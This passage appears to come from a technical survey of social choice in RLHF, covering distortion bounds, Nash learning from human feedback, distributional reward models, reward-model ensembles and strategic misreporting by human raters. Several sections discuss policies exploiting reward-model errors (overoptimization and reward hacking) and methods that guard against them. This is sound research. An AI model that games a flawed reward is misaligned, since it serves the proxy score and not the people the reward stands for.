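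Researchers who study voting often rescale each person's rewards to add up to 1. This removes differences in scale, but the result still depends on each person's zero point. Adding 10 to each of group B's rewards raises their total from 20 to 60, so after normalization its preferences look only a third as strong.

### Why pooled comparisons can't identify the average

Maximizing the average reward requires raters' rewards to share a scale but not a zero point, so it is one of the less demanding objectives. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous, noiseless comparisons, even with unlimited data.

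Tripling group B's rewards widens its gap between Q and P from 5 points to 15, but P still gets 80% of the votes because group A chooses P and group B chooses Q in both cases. P has the higher average reward if the gap is 5, and Q does if it is 15. An algorithm that receives the same data in both cases has to give the same ranking, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Noise in people's choices carries some information about how strongly they feel, but not enough to tell from the overall win rate which option has the higher average reward. Suppose η = 1 for everyone, 20% of people prefer Q to P by 5 points, and 80% prefer P by about 0.5. Q then wins half of the comparisons, and its average reward is 0.6 points higher than P's. If instead the 20% prefer P by 5 points and the 80% prefer Q by about 0.5, Q still wins half of the comparisons, but its average reward is 0.6 points lower.

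Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises in any choice model that isn't linear. In a linear model, every point of reward would add the same amount to the chance of winning, so the win rate would give the average difference in reward directly. The logistic curve flattens out, so strong preferences add less to the win rate per point than weak ones.

The possible loss is unlimited when rewards are unlimited. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by M points. The first option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large M is, so the pooled reward model always gives it the higher reward.

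Pooled comparisons are enough if people differ in a sufficiently regular way, such as with the symmetry that the sign estimator assumes, but the data can't confirm that people differ this way.

### Universal indifference and an even split

Objectives that account for inequality need still more information. For example, everyone in one population might value two responses equally and choose between them by coin flip, while in another, half the people strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. If each person makes one comparison, both populations produce the same data, with each response winning half the time.

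If the divided population's preferences are equally strong on both sides, the difference between an indifferent population and a divided one doesn't matter to someone maximizing the average reward, because the two responses have equal averages in either population. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to protect the worst-off. Either response is fine for the indifferent population, while each leaves half of the divided population badly served, and a compromise might be much better.

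Anonymous comparisons can show which option a population tends to prefer, but not why its raters disagree. Asking about more pairs doesn't necessarily help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that two populations with the same win rate for every pair are equally likely to produce any given dataset of such comparisons.

This limits what a distributional reward model can learn. When two responses each win half the time, the mean-and-variance model fits the data best if their predicted means are equal, whatever their standard deviations. The predicted spread must come from other pairs and from the model's assumption that scores are independent and normally distributed.

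*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a few answers per person can reveal. It describes each response by a vector of features φ and each person by a vector of weights θ of length one. A person's reward for a response is the dot product θ · φ.

Suppose the features are length and formality. In one population, half the people want long answers and half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, half want formal answers and half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. In both populations, every response wins half of its comparisons. An objective that penalizes spread should avoid unusually long answers in the first population and unusually formal ones in the second, but with only one comparison per person, the trainer can't tell which population the data came from. Ge and colleagues use a similar example to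 prove that such data can't identify the variance of rewards.

They also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average reward, which seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues. The method is to ask each person to compare two responses whose feature vectors differ by a randomly chosen direction q, and to record q if the person prefers the first response and zero otherwise. For a person with weights θ, the average recorded value is c · θ, where c is a known constant, because the person's answers depend on q only through its component along θ. Averaging over everyone and dividing by c gives the population's average weights.

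The theorems are compatible because Ge and colleagues assume that every person's weights have the same length. This gives the raters a common scale, which the comparisons don't provide, and rules out the case that makes the average impossible to identify, in which a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority.

### Distortion

Even if a method can't always find the best response, it may be possible to limit how much average reward it loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the learned policy. In the running example, P has an average reward of 6.6 and Q has 5.2, so choosing Q gives a distortion of 6.6/5.2 = 1.27. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population, given unlimited comparisons.

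*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that, without assumptions about utilities, every deterministic voting rule has unlimited distortion. With many voters, the best randomized rule ignores the votes and picks a winner uniformly at random.

Gölz and colleagues get much better results by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same η (which they write as β). Both assumptions matter for comparing different people's rewards. Because distortion is a ratio, it even depends on the zero point. If we add 10 to group B's rewards, choosing Q has a distortion of 8.6/7.2 = 1.19.

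With one comparison per person, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

The groupwise method of Brodkey and colleagues approaches this limit for each group, and the limit is close to η/2 when η is large. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak ones. For η = 4.6, suppose about 10.5% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and every other response at 0.05. Each response then wins half of its comparisons with any other, but a has an average reward of 0.105 and each of the others has 0.045. A method that uses only the comparison results therefore cannot identify a. If there are many responses, it will almost certainly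 choose a different one and get less than half the highest possible average reward.

Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL constraint, it picks the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can be about η when η is large but is never more than D², which grows like η²/4. For η = 4.6, D² is 5.5.

A KL constraint can make this much worse. Again with η = 4.6, suppose 96% of users value responses a, b and c at 0.22, 0 and 1, while 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the scores for a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. Response a beats c 4.6% of the time, while b beats c 4.9% of the time because of the minority. The reward model therefore scores b higher, although a's average reward is about five times as high (0.21 against 0.04).

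Without a constraint, this mistake is harmless because the policy would choose c. But if the reference policy hardly ever produces c, the constraint can keep c rare, and training will shift the policy from a to b. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion in cases like this can grow exponentially with η, and that the distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

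Later work is more favorable to standard training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. They find that for RLHF with clipped rewards, in a representative regime, distortion is roughly proportional to η times the logarithm of the largest mismatch. When the two distributions are the same, distortion is proportional to η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. Trainers can therefore avoid much of the distortion by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own responses.

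### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the optimal limit D exactly. Instead of fitting a reward for each response, it trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies:

max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. This is a symmetric game, so some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. In practice, trainers look for it through self-play, with opponents drawn from the policy's own earlier or current versions. A KL penalty on both players keeps them close to the reference policy.

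For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. If one response beats every other by a majority, as P does in the running example, the lottery always picks it.

Sometimes no response wins a majority against every other response. Suppose 30% of people rank three responses x, y, z, another 30% rank them y, z, x, and 40% rank them z, x, y. Then 70% prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z, and 70% prefer z to x. A single reward per response can't represent this cycle. The maximal lottery picks x 20% of the time, y 40% and z 40%. Each response wins half the time against this mixture, so no policy can beat it more than half the time on average.

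Nash learning uses only win rates, so changing the zero point or scale of a group's rewards doesn't affect the policy if the group's choices stay the same. But this also means the method doesn't account for how much people care. If group B's rewards were ten times as large and its choices stayed the same, S would average 19.6 and P 8.4, yet Nash learning would still pick P.

The proof of the distortion guarantee is short. For any rewards u and v between 0 and 1, Gölz and colleagues show that

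σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average reward. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives

0 ≤ η · (U_Nash/4 − ℓ · U_best),

where U is a policy's average reward. It follows that U_best/U_Nash is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. The corresponding proof for standard RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which is why its limit is D².

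Nash learning's guarantee holds for any reference policy and KL limit, as long as the policy is compared with the best policy that obeys the same limit. The guarantee requires the shared 0-to-1 scale and the common η, although the training method doesn't. It is also weak when raters choose reliably. In the running example, rewards range from 0 to 10 and η = 1, which corresponds to η = 10 on the 0-to-1 scale. D is then 5, so the policy might get only a fifth of the best possible average reward.

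### What richer feedback can recover

Shirali and colleagues used two answers from the same person to correct the average. Such pairs can also distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one. If someone repeats a comparison independently, the two answers agree half the time in the indifferent population and nearly always in the divided one. Even if each person in the divided population prefers one option by only one point, the answers agree 61% of the time.

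Ge and colleagues prove that the two comparisons don't have to be the same. Someone who chooses the longer answer once will do so again in the population divided over length, but in the population divided over formality, the first choice doesn't predict the second. The trainer can multiply the two recorded directions together and average over people to get the average products of the weights, then use these to calculate the variance of the reward for any response.

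Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, though this takes more people. One comparison per person determines the averages of all products of an odd number of weights, such as θ₁ or θ₁²θ₂. Every product of an even number of weights can be split into two products that each have an odd number, and a pair of answers from the same person determines its average. Together these averages determine the distribution.

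The answers to a single question can also identify the full distribution if the question asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one response. This works for almost every threshold of "strongly." The trainer has to control both the size and the direction of the difference between the responses.

These results require that rewards are linear in known features, that all raters' weight vectors have the same length, and that the trainer can choose response pairs whose features differ in any direction. The dataset must also record which two answers came from the same person, but it doesn't need to identify that person. The results extend to noisy choices, such as those in the Bradley-Terry model.

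They don't solve the zero-point problem. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which response y is worth 2 to everyone, while y′ is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare and the minimum both favor y. If we subtract one point from all the rewards of the people who prefer y′ and add one point to all the rewards of those who prefer y, then y′ is worth 2 to everyone and y is worth 1 or 3, so both rules favor y′. These shifts don't change anyone's choices, however many questions they answer.

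Ge and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that a response whose features are all zero has zero reward for everyone. Adding the same vector to every response's features would not change any of the choices, but it could change which responses appear to treat people unequally. A language model's internal features have no obvious zero that would justify this assumption.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose a trainer adds a near-copy of y to the choice between y and y′. In the indifferent population, each response gets a third of the votes. In the divided population, the people who like y split their votes between it and the copy, so y′ gets half. Every pairwise win rate is still 50% in both populations. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, in a model with hidden utilities, best-of-three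 choices identify essentially the whole distribution under suitable structural conditions.

Echenique and colleagues showed that response times can help identify the average reward if every rater needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. This is another assumption about comparability, because a naturally cautious rater takes longer to choose and will look as if they care less.

Direct ratings are the simplest alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average rating, even when the data don't show who gave which rating. Ratings also distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one, since indifferent people might all write 5 while divided people write 1 or 9.

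But least squares averages the scores people give, and people may use the same scale differently. Suppose group A's raters avoid extreme scores, so that their range of 2 to 8 shrinks to 4 to 6. They would then rate P at 6 and Q at 5. Q's average would be 5.2 and P's 5.0, so the trainer would choose Q even though nobody's opinion of either response had changed.

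## Whether the spread is disagreement or model error

Some of the spread in a reward distribution may come from the reward model's uncertainty about how any rater would score a response, rather than from disagreement among raters. Objectives that penalize spread or protect the lower tail treat all of it as disagreement. Someone who confuses the two may train the policy to avoid a response that every rater would like, or rely on an unreliable score because raters seem to agree on it.

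### Two responses with the same distribution

Response T, a new addition to the running example, is a confident answer to an obscure factual question. If T is correct, both groups will score it 8, and if it is wrong, both will score it 1. The reward model can't check the fact, but about 80% of similar answers have been correct, so it puts 80% of its probability on 8 and 20% on 1. This is also the correct distribution for P, which group A scores at 8 and group B at 1. Because T and P have the same distribution, with a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 2.8, a mean-and-variance model gives identical outputs for both, and so does a categorical model.

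The total variance has two parts. Let m_i be the model's best estimate of group i's reward, m the weighted average of these estimates, and v_i the expected squared error of the estimate for group i. Then

total variance = Σ w_i (m_i − m)² + Σ w_i v_i.

If the estimates are accurate, the first sum is the variance of the groups' true rewards, which is real disagreement. The second is the average error in predicting those rewards. For P, the estimates are 8 and 1 with no error, so the sums are 7.84 and 0. For T, both estimates are 6.6, and the sums are 0 and 7.84. (Raters who would score the same response differently on different days add a third part, their own inconsistency.)

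More labels remove model error but not disagreement. One rating of T from someone who knows the answer settles its reward for both groups, but P's ratings will keep splitting four to one however many people rate it. A few ratings may not reveal this split, however. Five randomly chosen raters all give P an 8 about a third of the time, and it takes fourteen to bring that chance below 5%.

### Two reasons for caution

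Caution about T protects against a faulty reward model. Training searches for responses with high predicted rewards, so it tends to find ones the model overrates. Suppose sixteen responses are each worth 5 to everyone, but the model's predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.8. The highest prediction will average 9.9, even though that response is still worth 5.

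*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts λ · α(x, y) from the predicted reward, where α estimates the model's uncertainty. The corrected score should never exceed the true reward, and should stay close to it for good responses. This works only if α is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. Subtracting the same amount from every response would leave the ranking unchanged.

None of this applies to P, because its average is known, so a trainer who picks P for its average of 6.6 gets 6.6. The reason to avoid P is that group B gets only 1, and how much that matters is a judgment about fairness. A utilitarian can reject the fairness argument and still want protection against faulty rewards.

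The two reasons can even lead to opposite rankings of responses. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group would choose T, because that group's expected reward is 6.6 from T, 5 from Q and 1 from P. Someone who wants a high average but distrusts uncertain estimates would choose P over T. The entropic value at θ = 1 is 2.61 for both P and T, so it can't reflect either preference.

### Reward model ensembles

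An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and differences between their scores suggest that the score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) uses ensembles this way. With reward models in place of raters, worst-case scoring takes the minimum of the ensemble's scores, and uncertainty-weighted scoring applies the variance penalty to them.

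Hahami and colleagues show that the plain average, the worst case and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of the entropic value. The formula is the same whether the scores come from ten models or ten people, so a reader can't tell from it whether a trainer is guarding against model error or against disagreement among raters.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much such models differ. They trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B on about 50,000 comparisons, added nine more output layers, froze the rest of the model and trained all ten output layers on the same data. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The scores varied widely even for a correct answer to a question about who created Superman.

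This spread can't come from differences between raters, because every layer learned from the same comparisons. It also misses errors that the layers share. All ten use the same frozen model, so if that model overrates long answers, all ten scores can be too high. Some of the spread is probably left over from the layers' random starting points, since all ten minimize the same convex loss and longer training should have brought them closer.

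With enough data, an ensemble would not penalize P, even though people disagree about it, because every member would learn the same score from the divided votes.

An ensemble of distributional reward models could separate disagreement from model error. The average of the members' variances estimates disagreement, and the variance of their means estimates error. These add up to the total variance. For P, ten well-trained members would each predict a mean of 6.6 and a variance of 7.84. For T, eight members might predict that everyone will give it 8 and two that everyone will give it 1, each with no variance. The trainer could then penalize error heavily and disagreement lightly, or the reverse.

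*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does something similar in simulation, with one weight for the ensemble's uncertainty and another for differences among its three simulated annotators. But those differences include random noise, and the method treats them as another sign of an unreliable reward, so the second weight is not a weight on fairness.

Other work uses one penalty for both rater disagreement and model error. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* trains on data that include HelpSteer2, where raters often disagreed, so its uncertainty estimates may include some of that disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues use the same variance-aware objective for an ensemble's errors and for differences in taste across a simulated population, and they list diversity of opinion as a source of noise in rewards.

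Zou and colleagues also tested DARC with three separately developed reward models. They normalized the models' scores for each prompt and applied the entropic formula twice, once across rewordings of an answer and once across the models. With tie-breaking, the chosen answers beat the baseline's on 248, 257 and 191 of 500 prompts and lost on 57, 49 and 81, as judged by each of the three models in turn. This is weak evidence of protection against model error, because the same models chose and judged the answers.

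### How much of the variance responses explain

Distributional preference learning starts from disagreement instead of error. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend its spread to represent hidden context and not uncertainty from limited data, so the spread can remain however much data the model sees. They measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[σ²(y)]),

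where μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance for a response y, and the outer variance and expectation run over responses. A value of 1 means that the responses explain all the variation in reward. For the four original responses in the running example, the means have a variance of 1.5 and the average variance within a response is 3.96, so r² is 0.27.

The researchers first checked the method on artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. For an option above 0.8, a hidden coin flip determined whether it was worth twice its number or nothing. The model correctly predicted high variance only for options above 0.8.

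On the HH-RLHF data, the mean-and-variance model's r² fell from 0.89 and 0.77 with one kind of label to 0.53 with both. The categorical model's r² was 0.63 for helpfulness labels, 0.53 for harmlessness labels and 0.41 for both together. Both models therefore had a lower r² when the data combined two standards. But the categorical model's r² on harmlessness labels alone was the same as the mean-and-variance model's on the mixture, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under one type of model and has no threshold that indicates disagreement.

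A low r² doesn't show why labels are inconsistent, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational and noisy choices as hidden context, so careless raters would lower r² just as raters who disagree would. If T replaced P in the running example and the model predicted the same distribution for T, r² would still be 0.27, even though about half of the average variance within responses would now be error.

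### Rewording as a sign of disagreement

DARC's default measure of disagreement is how much one reward model's score changes across rewordings of an answer. The model that writes the rewordings has to keep the facts, numbers, names and tone, and stay within 10% of the original length. People would presumably rate all the versions about the same, so most of the variation in scores is the reward model's own error. That variation could still help identify disagreement if reward models are least stable on subjects that divide people.

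Zou and colleagues compared this measure with the standard deviation of five people's ratings of the same answer. Across prompts, the rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for the answer's mean reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the most variation across rewordings, compared with 20 expected by chance.

That is a useful screening tool, but 0.65 may overstate the match. The researchers also report a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.31, which would normally correspond to about 0.45 on the first measure. On the other hand, a standard deviation estimated from five ratings is typically off by about 35%, and this noise lowers any correlation.

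The mismatches show that rater disagreement and the spread of the reward model's scores across rewordings are different kinds of quantity. When the prompt was what position you are in if you overtake the second person in a race, all five raters gave the correct answer the same score, but the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 across rewordings. Raters disagreed about a probability calculation that stopped before the final number, but the reward model's scores hardly changed. The spread also missed the disagreement over a request for children's activities based on famous paintings, where raters seem to have differed in taste.

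Human ratings mix several causes too. When asked for the third verse of a Rick Astley song, the baseline gave a rambling answer with extended lyrics. Raters scored the answer 3, 5, 6, 3 and 6. One rater who gave it a 3 objected that the song has no third verse, while another who gave it a 6 thought the answer had a point about the song's structure. These raters differed at least partly in what they knew or noticed. Avoiding this answer would help everyone, including those who rated it highly.

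### Why DARC's average rating rose

People rated DARC's answers higher on average than the baseline's. This is probably because DARC avoided some answers that the reward model had overrated, since protecting a minority doesn't by itself raise the average.

The results for prompts where raters disagreed most about the candidate answers support this explanation. Three competing rules in the table guard against an unreliable reward but are not designed to measure disagreement.

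| Selection rule | Mean rating | Spread among raters | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean reward | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Penalty for atypical answers | 7.81 | 0.85 | 6.94 |
| Penalty for uncertainty, from switching off parts of the reward model | 7.88 | 0.84 | 7.25 |
| Bonus for answers the language model finds likely | 7.95 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| DARC, entropic value | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
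| DARC with tie-breaking | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The penalty for atypical answers is based on *From Curiosity to Caution*. Zou and colleagues implemented it with a classifier trained to distinguish real prompt-answer pairs from mismatched or corrupted ones, a task that doesn't involve raters' preferences. Yet the three rules reduced the spread about half as much as DARC with tie-breaking did. DARC's additional reduction could come from detecting disagreement, or from rewordings being a better test of the reward model's reliability.

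Another analysis tries to separate these possibilities. Zou and colleagues sorted 500 prompts into five groups by the gap between the variation across rewordings and the human disagreement. They scored each method by its mean rating minus about two standard deviations. DARC with tie-breaking gained 0.85 over the baseline where the two measures matched best and 0.65 where they matched worst. If DARC worked mainly by detecting disagreement, its advantage should have shrunk more. The bonus for likely answers, which ignores disagreement, gained 0.12 in the best-matched group and 0.56 in the worst. (The gap compares reward-model points with rating points, so it's a rough measure of mismatch.)

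Some results don't fit an explanation based only on error. When Zou and colleagues added tie-breaking to a model trained to tolerate mislabeled preferences, the spread fell and the average rating barely changed, as the fairness account would predict. DeAL, a competing method that uses the reward model to choose each next word, optimized reward more strongly and raised the average human rating to 7.83, although it also increased the spread. The reward model was therefore accurate enough that optimizing it more strongly could still improve answers. Overall, the evidence that DARC protects against reward errors is stronger than the evidence that it protects a minority.

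### Asking a language model where people disagree

If a language model could predict how a population would split over a response, trainers would need fewer repeated ratings. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and compared the predicted share of raters choosing each label with the actual share.

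The correlation between predicted and actual variance was at most 0.23 for chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2, but reached 0.46 on hate speech. Two small models trained on thousands of human-labeled examples had correlations of only 0.00 and 0.02 on HelpSteer2, although one of them reached 0.55 on hate speech. Disagreement about chatbot answers may be harder to predict from the text, or there may be too few ratings per example to measure it well.

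Ni and colleagues also selected HelpSteer2 examples where between a third and half of the raters disagreed with the majority. Always guessing a 50–50 split would be off by at most 17 percentage points on these examples. Every language model was off by 18 points or more on average when asked directly for the split. The small trained models were off by 9 and 11 points, about the same as guessing 50–50.

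Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, made worse predictions than comparable chat models when people strongly disagreed. They won only 18% of the comparisons, and making them reason longer rarely helped. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions. Ni and colleagues examined 40 examples where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labeling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took raters' different backgrounds into account.

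These models are now old, and larger ones generally predicted disagreement better on HelpSteer2, so current models may do better. But predicting the majority's choice more accurately would not be enough. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, a model can predict the majority's choice correctly and with full confidence, yet fail to predict that the other 40% disagree. Ni and colleagues therefore treat confidence in an answer and prediction of disagreement as separate abilities.

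In some experiments, Banerjee and colleagues calculated each reward's variance from the range that a language model predicted for people's judgments, assuming that rewards were spread evenly across that range. If language models predict disagreement about aesthetic value as poorly as they predict disagreement about chatbot answers, much of the variance in those experiments came from the models' errors in predicting how much people differ.

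## Whose preferences each objective ends up serving

Even if rewards were comparable across raters and free of model error, the objective alone would not determine whose preferences the assistant serves. In the running example, maximizing the average selects P if group B supplies less than 37.5% of the ratings, Q if it supplies between 37.5% and 50%, and S above that. Recruiting different raters can therefore change the policy as much as switching from the average to the minimum. The outcome also depends on how the trainer divides raters into groups, whether raters answer honestly, and how strongly training optimizes the policy.

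### Who gives the feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured what happens when different people supply the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each judged five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response gave different scores about 85% of the time. In a regression that accounted for other traits, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. (These figures probably refer to odds, not to points on the rating scale.)

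The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the better-scoring model, perhaps because harsh raters identify more failures to avoid.

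A better score doesn't mean that a model serves its raters better, because GPT-4o-mini applied the same standard to every model and the researchers did not ask conservative or Black participants which model they preferred. Raters within each group were also far from unanimous about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group:

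| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating per response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Some of these differences may come from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 distinct responses, and raters fully agreed on roughly 260 of those. But averaging also leaves one label per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The majority label therefore probably did worse because it discards information about how many people disagreed and by how much.

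A developer can also decide whose feedback to buy. In the method of Ding and colleagues, which replaces some of an AI model's guesses about people's preferences with true answers, three other models estimate how wrong each guess is. The developer then repeatedly buys the true answer with the greatest value of, approximately,

(expected reduction in error) × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(p−1).

Here U_i is one minus the average squared error in person i's labels, and w_i is larger for members of a group the developer wants to favor. A lower p gives more priority to people whose labels are still inaccurate.

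The researchers chose a random tenth of the simulated people as the favored group. With p = 1, doubling these people's weight gave them over a third of the budget. Their labels became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, and everyone else's became less accurate. Lowering p to −5 reduced this shift. When all weights were equal, lowering p had little effect, which makes sense because someone with a label accuracy of 0.77 then counts only about 26% more than someone at 0.82.

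These priorities hardly affected the trained policies. Across four settings of the weight and p, each measure of how well the policy predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data. Choosing questions by this method instead of at random added at least 0.37 points. However, the policy received each person's profile, so it didn't have to compromise between people. A randomly chosen group also has no distinctive tastes, so the policy could learn about its members from everyone else's answers. A minority with unusual preferences might depend much more on whether the developer asks its members.

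### Where the trainer draws group boundaries

Maxmin requires dividing people into groups, unlike maximizing the average, which requires a weight for each person. Moving the boundaries between groups can change the maxmin policy even when nobody's opinion changes.

Suppose group B has two halves that disagree only about Q. One half scores it 9 and the other 3, so group B's average is still 6. With A and B as the groups, the maxmin lottery gives the second half an average of only 2.75. If the trainer treats the halves as separate groups, the maxmin policy stops producing Q and produces P and S equally often, which gives all three groups an average of 5.

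The table shows this and other ways to divide the raters, without a KL penalty. In the divisions that include group C, the 1% of raters who score everything near zero, group B has 19% of the raters.

| Groups used for maxmin | Policy | Group A's reward | Group B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | P 12.5%, Q 87.5% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| A and the two halves of B | P 50%, S 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Everyone in one group | P | 8.0 | 1.0 |
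| Two groups with the same mix of A and B | P | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | R | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A, and B merged with C | P 9%, Q 91% | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Maximizing the average selects P in every row. Weighting subgroup averages by size gives the same result as averaging over people directly, so the subgroup boundaries don't matter as long as each person keeps the same weight. Dropping group B's raters from the data does change the average, because it reduces their weights to zero. P's average rises from 6.6 to 8, and both maxmin and the average then select P.

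The fourth row shows why maxmin over demographic groups may not protect people with a minority taste. If young and old raters both consist of 80% A and 20% B, both age groups prefer P on average, and maxmin over age groups always produces P. The same happens whenever B raters make up less than 37.5% of every age group. In the 80/20 example, a developer could report that the policy maximizes the reward of the worst-off age group, even though a fifth of users get a reward of 1.

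The finest division puts each rater in their own group. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this case by maximizing average welfare while guaranteeing every person a minimum. They measure welfare relative to choosing between two options at random, so a negative value means the model serves a person worse than a coin flip would. The best policy under such a guarantee also maximizes a weighted average of welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Raising the minimum as far as possible gives a maxmin policy.

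They applied this to the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses for the Community Alignment dataset. When people's choices were highly consistent, both ordinary RLHF and maximizing the average left some people worse off than random choice. The guarantee prevented this, but average welfare fell as the guaranteed minimum rose. A few people accounted for this fall, and removing any of them would have helped everyone else. Real populations can therefore include people like group C, who greatly affect the policy when treated as a separate group.

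### When raters misreport

The maxmin lottery gives both groups 5.375 if they report their scores honestly. Suppose group B's members understate every score by 2. Their reported scores for Q and S are now 4 and 7, so group B seems worse off than group A when the policy produces Q. The policy then produces Q five times in six and S otherwise. Group B's true average rises to 6.5, and group A's falls to 4.5. If group B understated its scores by 7, the policy would always produce S, group B's favorite.

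Group A can cancel the effect by understating its own scores by the same amount. But if both groups keep understating their scores, the scores stop being a guide to which group is worse off.

Raters can lie this way only if they give numerical scores, because subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change any comparison. When raters give comparisons instead, the developer sets the zero points, and shifting group B's zero point down by 2 has the same effect as the false reports, even if every rater is honest.

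Understating all scores equally doesn't change the outcome under the average, but other lies can. On a scale from 0 to 10, group B's most effective lie against P is to score P at 0 and Q at 10. P would then average 6.4 and Q 6.0, so P would still win. If group B were 25% of raters instead of 20%, the same lie would make Q win.

A KL penalty makes lying easier, because even a small change in the reported rewards moves some probability. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy trained on the average of honest rewards gives group B an expected reward of 2.3. If the group instead reports 0 for P and 10 for both Q and S, it gets 3.3. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when training maximizes total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a group can gain by understating the value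 of its least favorite response, whatever the other groups report. The proof assumes that the group likes some responses better than others, that it gives even its least favorite some value, and that the trained policy gives every response some probability. Groups may also gain by overstating their size. If group B claimed to be more than 37.5% of the population, the average would select Q even if all scores were honest.

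Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF is also open to manipulation because it ranks responses by their Borda count. Suppose group B made up 30% of raters and everyone always chose the response they liked better. P would win 70% of its comparisons and Q 67%. If group B's members falsely claimed to prefer Q to S, Q's win rate would rise to 77%. The policy would then produce Q, which gives them 6, instead of P, which gives them 1.

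Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a different conclusion for raters who always choose consistently. They prove that these raters gain nothing by lying in ordinary RLHF if the model faces the same kinds of choices in use as in training. The results are compatible because their model chooses between two options with probabilities based on the scores, which has the same effect on everyone's welfare as asking a random rater each time. A false answer then only makes the rater's less preferred option more common. When training instead selects the response with the highest score, a rater can benefit from a lie that changes which response is selected.

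Even in that setting, raters can benefit from exaggerating if honest raters are sometimes inconsistent. A rater who mildly prefers an option might honestly choose it 73% of the time, but could make the model favor it more by choosing it every time.

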